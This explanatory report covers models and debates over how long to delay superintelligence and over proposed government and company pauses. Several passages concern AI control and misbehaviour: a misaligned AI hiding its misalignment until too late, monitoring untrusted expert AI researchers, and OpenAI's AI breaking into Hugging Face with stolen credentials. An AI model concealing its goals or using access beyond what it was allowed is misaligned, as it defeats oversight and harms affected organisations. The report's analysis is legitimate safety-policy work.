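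As the risk falls, another year of research removes less of it, and people who die while waiting miss a launch that is more likely to succeed. The gain from waiting another year equals the loss when the risk reaches about 19%, after 9.4 years.

More generally, let *m*₀ be the yearly hazard of death before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the hazard after a successful one (1/1,400), and *s* the rate at which the launch risk *r* falls. Someone who waits until time *T* can expect to live this many more years:

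(1 − e^(−*m*₀*T*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*T*) × (1 − *r*)/*m*₁

The first term counts years lived while waiting. The second counts years after the launch, multiplied by the chance of surviving until then and the chance that the launch succeeds. The total is greatest when *r* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*). If the risk is already below this level, launching immediately is best. When the risk falls by 10% a year, *s* is about 0.105, which gives the 19%.

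These are some of the best delays in Bostrom's model:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

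Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. The 14.3 is a misprint, which a reader who rebuilt the model pointed out in the comments on the paper.

The best delay is shorter when safety improves very slowly or very fast than at rates in between. With an initial risk of 80%, the longest best delay is about 20 years, when the risk falls by 2–3% a year. It is 14.3 years if the risk falls by 1% a year and 1.9 years if it falls by 90%. When progress is slow, waiting is less worthwhile because people keep dying while the launch gets hardly any safer. With no progress at all, the formula gives the 97% threshold from the simplest model. When progress is fast, it is worth waiting for a much lower risk, about 1% if the risk falls by 90% a year, but researchers get there quickly.

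The calculation assumes that everyone has a constant 1/40 chance of dying each year, which makes short delays look more harmful than they are. At that rate, about 200 million people would die next year, more than three times the real number. Most people now alive are young or middle-aged, and most of their deaths are decades away. With a yearly chance of 1%, which is more realistic for the next decade, the best delay for a 20% risk falling by 10% a year rises from eight months to between eight and nine years. For delays of several decades, the assumption could make the harm look smaller than it is, because the people alive today will be old by then.

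The average also hides conflicting interests. In the same case, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should want an immediate launch, while someone whose yearly chance stays around 0.3% should want to wait about 21 years. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. He argues that a society should delay less if it gives extra weight to the interests of its worst-off members.

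He also varies how people value long lives. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, distant centuries count for little, and the best delay for an initial 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best delay drops to zero. Adding a moderate dislike of gambling with one's life raises it to 1.1 years. Under the same assumptions but with an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is 8.4 years, and the launch then has about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

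### Why the paper favours a late pause

So far the model assumes that developers could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom next separates the years before AGI is ready from any pause between finishing it and releasing it. Like Larsen and colleagues, he expects safety research to make the most progress late in the process. In his case, this is just after AGI is ready, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their research.

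In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk is 50% today, it will be 39% when AGI is ready, 27% four months later and 20% after another year. The best pause ends then, after 1.3 years, because a further year would remove only about one percentage point. If developers waited those 1.3 years before AGI existed instead, the risk would fall only from 39% to 36%.

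Bostrom therefore sometimes recommends speeding up the early years. If developers in this scenario could build AGI immediately, their best choice in his model would be to do so, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch with a risk of about 26%. His motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice depends heavily on rates of progress that Bostrom assumed rather than measured. If researchers learned little from the finished system, or couldn't study it safely, there would be much less reason to hurry to build it. The plan also requires that somebody can stop once the system is ready to use.

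In another model, the length of the pause depends on test results. Researchers don't know how dangerous the finished system is, and they test it each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that time. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because systems that keep passing can launch early. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

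Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy, because a real pause could have effects that the models leave out. If a government exempted national security, for example, AI work could move to the military, with less public oversight. People who warned of a disaster could lose credibility if none came. A pause could also cause a recession and leave people more inclined to fight over what they have.

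### Counting future generations

Bostrom cites a simpler model by Binder (2021) for finding the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of reaching a good future. Delay is harmful in this model only because something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might destroy humanity first. Binder's rule is to wait as long as the chance of a safe launch is growing by a larger percentage per year than the yearly risk of extinction from these other causes.

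Suppose the launch risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, while the background hazard is 0.1% a year. Waiting a year raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%. That is 25 times the hazard, so humanity should wait. After about 29 years, the launch risk is about 1%, and another year raises the chance of success by only about 0.1%. This gain is about equal to the hazard, so humanity should launch.

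For the same launch risk and the same progress, Bostrom's basic model gives a delay of eight months, compared with 29 years in Binder's. Nearly all of the difference comes from the hazard each model uses. When life after a successful launch is very long, the two formulas are almost the same, except that Bostrom's uses one person's 2.5% yearly chance of dying and Binder's uses humanity's 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. At today's rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during a 29-year delay even if humanity survived.

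Binder's model also implies that safety research could make extinction more likely. A government that thought it had a 1% chance of being destroyed each year would launch once the risk from launching fell to about 9%, although it would be best for humanity to wait until that risk fell to 1%. If a new safety technique lowered the risk from 15% to 8%, the government might launch a system that it would otherwise have held back.

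In 2003, Bostrom argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. If civilisation could last a billion years after the launch, a ten-year delay would lose one part in 100 million of its value. That delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than a millionth of a percentage point. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years.

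An essay addressed to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, argues that this reasoning doesn't apply neatly to AI. Unlike an asteroid, AI systems that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation of their own. If they were conscious and their lives went well, a utilitarian who counts everyone's well-being equally would have no reason to prefer a human future. The essay concludes that the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species. It accepts that extinction would be terrible for the people who died, but weighs that against the medical progress people would miss if AI were delayed. For people who put the risk of extinction below about 15%, the essay favours speeding AI up.

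The essay accepts that utilitarians could argue for delay on other grounds, for instance that AI systems won't be conscious or that misaligned ones will cause enormous suffering, but finds that they rarely do. One critic replied that a civilisation of AI systems would probably not care about the things people value. Another said the essay had simply asserted that such a civilisation might be as valuable as ours. The essay's defence was that nobody knows, and that the AI civilisation could just as easily be better.

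That defence doesn't defeat the case for delay, because the stakes are so large that even a small expected difference in value matters. If an AI civilisation would on average be worth 90% as much as a human one, a takeover would lose a tenth of the future's value. Lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point would still justify a delay of a million years on the billion-year assumption. The utilitarian case fails only if an AI civilisation would on average be worth about as much as a human one, or more. The essay is right that supporters of delay need an argument about how the two compare, unless they are content to say that they prefer humanity to survive.

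### Häggström's objections and Bostrom's replies to readers

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom as one of the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, but he finds the new paper reckless. He objects that it ignores future generations, whom many living people care about, and that Bostrom measures well-being when he should ask what people want. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, but nobody has shown that people would accept Bostrom's trade either.

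Häggström also wants informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, since he thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. A patient chooses to have risky surgery, but most people would have no say in a launch. Jan Kulveit similarly complained in the forum comments that the surgery comparison lets a utilitarian planner decide on the patient's behalf. Bostrom replied that it can be useful to analyse a patient's options whoever decides, and that the real decision about AI probably won't be made in a fully legitimate way.

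That reply explains why the calculation could be useful to someone making the decision, but it doesn't give anyone the right to launch. A person with a terminal illness may accept a 20% risk of death for themselves, but a launch would also impose that risk on healthy children.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing an excuse in case people object to rushing, because he can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as general support for speeding AI up. Bostrom agreed this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying on message. He defended the work as one part of a more complex moral view, in which the interests of people now alive would have some weight.

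The commenter habryka thought that this view deserved hardly any votes. He argued that earlier generations who followed it would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments use an even narrower standard, since they spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. The distinction matters here because even a small concern for future people changes the result.

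The reader who found the misprint tested this by asking how long people would wait if they gave up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the self-interested choice is to launch after eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Someone willing to accept 1,008 years would wait 11 years, which would lower the risk of extinction from about 19% to about 6%. If people gave up half their life expectancy, every delay in Bostrom's main table would be at least 28 years.

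As a second test, the same reader pointed out that a 97% chance that everyone dies gives the same life expectancy as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves some people alive to have descendants. Bostrom labels the 97% figure as acceptable in one table of his paper, but he replied that he meant the simplest model to show only that a launch would increase life expectancy up to that level of risk. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance. But he also treats substantial risks as acceptable in his more cautious models, so the comparison still applies to them with smaller numbers.

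Other readers objected to the list of possible outcomes. One feared that a few people could use obedient AI systems to dominate everyone else forever, which might be worse than death. Several asked why the paper treated superintelligence as almost the only way to live much longer. Bostrom does model a fall in the death rate before the launch. In one scenario with an initial risk of 80%, the best pause increases from about six years to 18 if the death rate falls to the level he expects after a successful launch. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. In the comments, he agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer delay, but noted that progress had been slow.

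One reader worried that the launch date would keep receding, since each year a new calculation would recommend the same wait. In the basic model it wouldn't, because the best time to launch is when risk falls to a certain level, and every year of progress brings that level closer. Bostrom acknowledges that the date could still keep receding in practice if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

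### Whether each extra year is worth less

Bostrom's basic model assumes that research lowers the risk by the same proportion every year, so each year removes fewer percentage points than the last. In an online exchange about the value of slowing the period when AI rapidly improves its own software, the philosopher William MacAskill made the stronger claim that this value rises no faster than the logarithm of the slowdown's length. If it rises exactly that fast, every doubling of the length adds the same value, so going from six months to a year helps as much as going from ten years to 20. MacAskill would concentrate on short delays because going from six months to a year should be far easier to achieve.

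MacAskill's reasons were that most research has diminishing returns and that nobody can do better than solve a problem completely. He also thought even a short pause would keep people from being taken by surprise and help them prepare for later decisions.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied that longer delays may be worth more when humanity has to solve several problems and failing at any of them would ruin the outcome. As an example, he gave the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10) and its fourth power. If *x* is the delay in years, *f* can stand for the chance of solving one problem. It starts at 50%, and every ten years of delay halve the chance of failure. The fourth power is the chance of solving four such problems if they are independent.

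| Years of delay | One problem solved | All four solved |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% |
| 40 | 97% | 88% |

The first decade adds 25 percentage points to the chance of solving any one problem, and the second adds 12.5. The chance of solving all four rises by about 25 points in the first decade and about 27 in the second. Solving one problem is worth little if the others will probably remain unsolved, so progress on each becomes more valuable as the chances of solving the others improve. In this example, the returns increase for the first ten years and then diminish. With only two problems, they would diminish from the start.

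The speed of progress matters at least as much as the number of problems. In Wei Dai's example, extending the delay from ten years to 20 adds 12.5 points even for one problem, while extending it from six months to a year adds less than two. But if researchers worked ten times as fast and halved the remaining chance of failure every year, going from six months to a year would add about 14 points for all four problems, and going from ten years to 20 would add a fifth of a point. MacAskill's preference for short delays makes sense if AI can do most of the research quickly, and Wei Dai's examples make sense if the problems are more like philosophy.

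Wei Dai gave two more reasons why later years could be worth more. Generations of more intelligent people might grow up during a long delay and speed up the work. Humanity might also eventually become wise enough to make good decisions about AI, in which case the last bit of progress before that point would be extremely valuable. Both could happen, but neither has an estimated date, and the first depends on the biological methods that Benson-Tilsen hopes to develop.

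Applying Binder's rule to Wei Dai's function, with Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5% as the hazard, gives a best delay of about nine years for one problem and 26 years for all four. At that death rate, nearly half of the people alive at the start would die during the 26 years.

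## Plans to hold back superintelligence for years

Bostrom tried to calculate how long a delay should last if somebody could impose one. Two groups have worked on how governments might do so. The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to slow AI development together, so that superintelligence arrives in about 2040. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international agreement to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

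### The 2040 plan

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look*, so one of the people who proposed buying time in 2022 has now helped write a detailed plan for doing it. The plan is a story that runs to 2040, in which the US government makes good decisions and other governments behave as the authors expect. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not acted.

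Kokotajlo gave four principles in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The first is to buy time by having AI improve at an ordinary pace each year instead of in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly. The second is that companies should publish nearly everything about how they train their models. The third is that many companies and countries should have advanced AI, so that no small group can dominate the rest. The fourth is that progress should be reversible, so that if the deal collapses, neither country can race faster than it could have before.

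The plan limits both chips and capabilities. The two governments would jointly control the supply of AI chips, trace the existing ones and move almost all of them into licensed data centres. To slow progress, they would let companies train stronger models only up to a common ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time. In about 2035, they would pause progress by holding the ceiling at the level of the best human experts for around five years.

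Each country would regulate its own companies and send auditors into the other's data centres, so there would be no global regulator. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote some of the plan's text and explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He reports that the authors expect the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in huge buildings that use as much electricity as a power station produces. The devices for monitoring the chips would take another year or two to develop and might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

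During the pause, a very large number of expert-level AI systems would work on alignment. People wouldn't have to trust these systems at first, because companies would keep them in secure data centres while people and other AI systems monitored them. Researchers would hand over more of the work as they learned to make the systems more trustworthy. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in ten years. He thinks a billion aligned AI researchers, each working at 100 times human speed, could plausibly do it in a few years.

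Rodriguez asked him why a few months wouldn't be enough. He answered that a misaligned AI might understand that it was misaligned and hide this until it was too late, so researchers can't rely on noticing each fault and fixing it. They may have to stop several times and repeat a training run with a different design. Safer designs may also take longer to train.

The pause would end when people were very confident that their AI systems were aligned, which the authors guess could be around 2040. If alignment were still unsolved then, the pause could continue indefinitely. Once the pause ended, governments would give the aligned systems final control over things like nuclear weapons, while people continued to make ordinary policy. No government could break the deal after that, so waiting would be much less risky. Alexander thinks the systems should take until 2100 to build superintelligence if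 they need to, but in the story they start almost at once.

The difficulty is that much of the evidence for handing control to AI systems would come from those same systems. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a reader's review, notes that the plan seems to deliberately avoid calling the handover wise.

Alexander gives several reasons for not going more slowly. Arms-control agreements often collapse. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, and it has since expired. Chips and training methods also improve, so an AI that now needs a data centre the size of a city may one day need only a university's computers, which nobody could keep track of. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might eventually build a dangerous AI, although the authors calculate that this would take more than ten years. During a longer delay, the world would also still face the risks of nuclear war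 and engineered pandemics.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the length of a slowdown is a poor measure of its value. A five-year slowdown in which capable AI systems do a lot of relevant safety research could reduce the danger much more than a ten-year pause while AI is too weak to teach researchers much. It puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, 50% if they only cap compute for ten years with no exception for safety research, and 20% without any slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but they imply that using the time well adds more (45 percentage points) than the slowdown alone (30 points).

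Kokotajlo is less hopeful, putting the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but thinks the alternatives are worse. The authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

### The draft international agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a much lower limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would ban any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) calculations. Smaller runs would need approval and monitoring unless they used less than a hundredth of that amount. Some published models are already above the limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many calculations to train. Companies could keep selling the models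 they have, but they couldn't train another one on that scale.

Because training methods keep improving, the agreement also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect. The proposal aims to keep these bans as narrow as possible and compares them to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research.

Anyone who owned more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-proof devices to replace the inspectors. The United States and China would be the first members of a governing council, and each could use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other. They would encourage other countries to join by offering security and access to AI, or pressure them with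 sanctions. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If only the United States and China paused, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The agreement would last until the main problems of alignment are solved, which could take decades. Its members could change the limits as they learned more.

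The two plans would produce very different amounts of research. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would stop AI development before any system can automate AI research, because such a system could quickly lead to superintelligence. That leaves most of the work to people. If about 600 safety researchers, the number in the 2025 count, worked for 30 years, they would do 18,000 researcher-years of work. Alexander expects tens of billions of researcher-years under the 2040 plan. The draft agreement makes sense if nobody can trust research by such powerful AI, or if alignment depends on steps that must be done one after another and that extra workers can't speed up. Otherwise, it gives up most of the research that the extra time could have produced.

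Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would delay useful AI, give up America's technological lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and hurt companies and investors. They also say it could help authoritarian governments, though they think current AI development is more likely to do that. They believe the agreement would work if governments adopted it today, but admit that governments aren't willing to and that further progress in AI could make it ineffective.

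### Turning time into safety

Both plans assume that researchers can use extra time to make AI safer. The economist Li Gan has calculated how productive they would need to be. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. At any moment, the hazard is

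(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the hazard of using the current model and *k* × *v* is the hazard of making it more capable at speed *v*. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the total hazard. A pause in capability research removes *k* × *v* but leaves *h*, because the current model could still cause a catastrophe.

A regulator promises to keep the hazard below a cap and to finish before a deadline. In Gan's main example, the cap is about 4.9% a month for the three leading companies combined. Under the deadline, no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up with a company that had stopped.

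Most of these figures come from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests capping risk at 1% a month for each company and admits that this is extremely high. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure in each hour of flight, and an AI takeover would be far worse than a plane crash.

The example covers the period between an AI that can fully automate programming and one that beats the best human experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard about 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times to bring it below the cap. If all the compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the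 original 18 plus 12 months of permitted delay.

The company also has to develop the AI during this time. Gan proposes spending the first year entirely on safety research and then developing the AI as originally planned, a year late. The company's compute will have quadrupled by then, so the same capability research will take an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety.

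Whether this works depends on how productive safety research is. If it were only 57% as productive as in Gan's main case, 17 months of work would take the full 30, with no time left for anything else. These are Gan's results for different levels of productivity:

| Productivity of safety research, compared with the main case | Can the regulator keep both promises? | Chance of catastrophe | Loss to customers over five years |
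|---|---|---:|---:|
| Below 57% | No | – | – |
| 57–69% | Unknown | – | – |
| 69% | Yes | 8% | 13% |
| 100%, cheapest method | Yes | 8% | 4.1% |
| 100%, safest method shown | Yes | 2% | 13% |

The policy can therefore lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% even if safety research is less productive than in the main case. But these numbers rest on judgements. Every result in the table depends on how much a month of safety research lowers the risk of an AI takeover, which nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project guessed that a cap on risk would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that drop as the effect of a year's pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to cause it.

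The model also makes two convenient assumptions. The first is that the company's compute keeps doubling every six months even if customers get nothing for 30 months, as they do in the safest version of the policy. In practice, investors might not pay for chips that earned no money. The second is that a regulator can tell safety research from capability research, which the AI Futures Project thinks would be very difficult. The project suggests requiring companies to publish the results of their safety work. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then have to share it with its competitors.

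If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make matters worse, because people spend longer using dangerous models that never become safer. In one of Gan's examples, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of compute raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points when safety research is useless. So buying time should be the default only when there is at least some evidence that the time will be productive.

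Gan also tested the idea that a delay is most valuable late in development. In the main case, the best option is to pause for a year at the start, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 15%. Waiting is better if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later. Even then, the best time to pause is in the tenth of the 18 months, which lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. These results conflict with Larsen and colleagues less than they seem to, because an AI that can automate programming already exists when Gan's example starts, so the whole period is late by the standards of 2022.

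### When rivals would keep to a pause

Scott Alexander thinks China might accept a deal because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. But a country that agrees to pause may still want to cheat. Two papers from 2026 use game theory to work out when a country wouldn't want to.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose whether to race or pause, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The best choice depends mainly on how bad each country thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning. It also depends on the size of the lead, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how sure the countries are that superintelligence is possible.

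A simplified version shows how the choice changes. Suppose winning safely is worth 1 to a country, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If both countries pause, each has an equal chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. If only one races, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise it wins. If both race, they have equal chances of winning, but hurrying raises the chance of catastrophe to 25%.

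When the rival pauses, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so it is better than pausing only if *C* is below about 2.3. When the rival races, racing is worth 0.375 − 0.25*C* and pausing is worth −0.15*C*, so racing is better if *C* is below 3.75. If both countries put *C* at 2, each will race whatever the other does. If both put it at 3, each wants to do what the other does, as in the stag hunt that Carlsmith describes. If both put it at 5, each will pause even if the other races.

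Roussel and colleagues find the same three situations, and a fourth that occurs when the countries are unequal. In the fourth, the leader would prefer to pause because it expects to win anyway, but the country behind sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level. A pause is easier when winning gives less of an advantage over the loser, or when neither country is sure that superintelligence is possible.

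They accept that the conditions for a stable pause are probably limited now, but argue that these conditions are improving because more people fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes opinion polls and expert statements, which may not reflect what governments believe. Two of the seven authors also have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

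Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that an agreement may become harder to keep even if everyone obeys it. In the main example, one country is six months behind another and makes about four-fifths of its progress by learning from the leader. Learning from the leader helps less as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. If both countries freeze their capabilities for three years while their stocks of chips keep growing, a follower that starts cheating after one year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. By then, the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed, but the leader has less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

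Faster detection costs more. Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. A country that is caught gets 1, because the other side starts racing again. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time is about 32%, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5. Each country will pay at most 1.5 points for monitoring, because at a higher price it would do better to race. With Gan's monitoring costs, this is enough for the first 18.9 months. The limit changes a lot with the assumptions:

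| Assumption | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---:|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Follower commits to as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Countries equally capable, and a 12-month advance is decisive | 12.4 |

None of these is close to the five-year pause in the 2040 plan, but they are not forecasts, because Gan chose the points without evidence of what governments want. The model also assumes a cheating country can use its full research programme. Under the 2040 plan, inspectors would watch nearly all of that country's chips, so it would have to rely on hidden ones or expel the inspectors, which the other side would notice immediately. Finally, the model assumes that it matters if the follower is ahead for a while,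 although in the main example the leader still reaches the final stage first after it restarts.

Gan's result does support the plan's principle of reversibility, because chips that pile up during a pause would speed up any later race. The plan suggests that the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and that China build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its centres if the deal broke down, so each would destroy its own to keep the other from capturing them. Both would then return to a smaller, agreed stock of chips. It is hard to imagine either government putting its most valuable machines within easy reach of its main rival, but a plan that lets chip production continue needs some way to get rid of the chips.

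The two papers disagree about the effect of fear. In Roussel and colleagues' paper, a country that is more afraid of catastrophe is more willing to pause. In Gan's model, that fear can also weaken the agreement. If racing is as dangerous as the AI Futures Project's example implies, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, even after it catches the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so it has no reason to comply. Safety research gradually makes racing less dangerous and the leader's threat to race more believable, but in that version of the model the agreement can hold only between about the sixth and tenth months.

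### The dangers of enforced delay

Carlsmith thinks people who accept that AI could destroy humanity can't simply dismiss restraint. If humanity can survive only by slowing down, they need a better plan than continuing anyway and dying. But he also thinks enforcing a long delay could be dangerous.

One of Carlsmith's biggest doubts about enforcement is whether governments could detect secret work on better training methods. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A project with 1.5% would need about four years, whereas the 2040 plan expects it to take ten or more for hidden chips to become a serious danger. The two figures aren't directly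 comparable, because catching up with the leader is only part of what such a project would have to do. Progress would probably slow during a pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments, though AI systems might speed up the secret research.

Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could probably hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he is much less sure about decades. The 2040 plan estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years, and one of its authors puts the risk from a secret project at around 20%. If the yearly chance of breakdown stayed the same, an agreement would have a one in eight chance of lasting 30 years, which is about how long it would take for the first enhanced children to be born and become researchers. This is a serious problem for any plan that depends on waiting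 several decades.

#### Concentrated power

Carlsmith worries most that enforcement could give a few people too much power. Within one country, a regulator can approve AI systems without building or controlling any, much as aviation authorities approve planes, but no neutral body can do this between countries. One country might use military force to stop the others, or several might merge their AI work into a single project. The surveillance needed to catch every secret researcher would itself be frightening.

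He mentions several possible protections, including dividing oversight among separate bodies, making their work public and having their powers expire unless governments renew them. The 2040 plan tries to avoid the problem by keeping many companies in competition and leaving each country to regulate its own. One commenter on the announcement doubted that this would last, arguing that politicians would take over the AI companies if they really believed superintelligence was coming. Carlsmith also points out that AI development without any restraint could concentrate power in companies and governments, so restraint could make the problem better or worse.

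Inspectors also need to judge when development can safely continue, and for this they may have to see how a company trains its models. Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that anything it showed to an international body would reach China. Hidden projects could then use it. The 2040 plan would make the research public despite this risk. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that 38% of progress would then leak in a form that secret projects could use, compared with 7% if countries kept their methods as secret as possible. But outsiders would get 90% of the information they needed to judge safety, compared with none under that secrecy. The draft agreement mostly avoids the problem for now by banning more powerful models, but its members would have to deal with it before lifting the ban.

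#### Uneven restraint

If democracies slow down and authoritarian countries don't, the authoritarian countries may catch up or take the lead. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. An agreement could in principle prevent this by freezing every country at its current level, but in practice the leader is likely to lose some or all of its advantage.

Gan gives an example in which restraint by one country increases the danger for everyone. If the leading country caps its monthly risk while its rival keeps racing, the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%, but the chance of a catastrophe somewhere rises from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader mainly in the last and most dangerous stage, when the rival can catch up and run equally dangerous models. Spreading the delay over the whole period works much better.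 One such rule, which gives 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety, lowers the global risk to 41%.

Kokotajlo thinks the United States should still start by regulating its own companies and then invite China to do the same. Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models, so slowing American progress would slow theirs too. This slowdown is already part of Gan's example, so it doesn't make a one-sided cap safe, but it does give the leader some time to negotiate before losing its lead.

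#### Lost benefits

Carlsmith also weighs the benefits that a long delay would postpone. Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, which Carlsmith thinks is a serious moral mistake. He compares two losses from waiting a year, the deaths of about 0.75% of the world's population and perhaps a 0.1% chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects a reduction of that size to be easy for the first few years, but perhaps not for decades.

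This affects how a pause should end. Some supporters would wait for a formal proof of safety or for almost every expert to agree. Carlsmith objects that other dangers continue in the meantime, so waiting may eventually do more harm than good even though some risk from AI remains. He prefers safety standards for each new level of capability to a single long pause that ends once alignment is "solved". The moving ceiling in the 2040 plan is closer to his approach than the ban in the draft agreement.

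The plan's proponents reply that its slowdown would give up very little. Semafor quotes Kokotajlo as saying, "We're not exactly de-growthers." In the plan's story, the economy roughly doubles every year, governments pay everyone a generous income, and only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by the mid-2030s. Alexander hopes that AI will cure cancer by 2035. All of this requires AI systems as capable as the best human experts. The draft agreement would not allow anyone to build such systems, so its supporters have to argue instead that the danger is great enough to justify going without these benefits, possibly for decades.

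## Pauses that AI companies took in 2026

Governments have not adopted either the 2040 plan or the draft agreement, but in 2026 the two leading AI companies briefly stopped some of their own work. OpenAI did so twice after security failures, and Anthropic delayed a large training run even though it had not had a new security failure.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It reviewed each task before letting it resume. On 7 August, it decided that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability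 in its safety rules.

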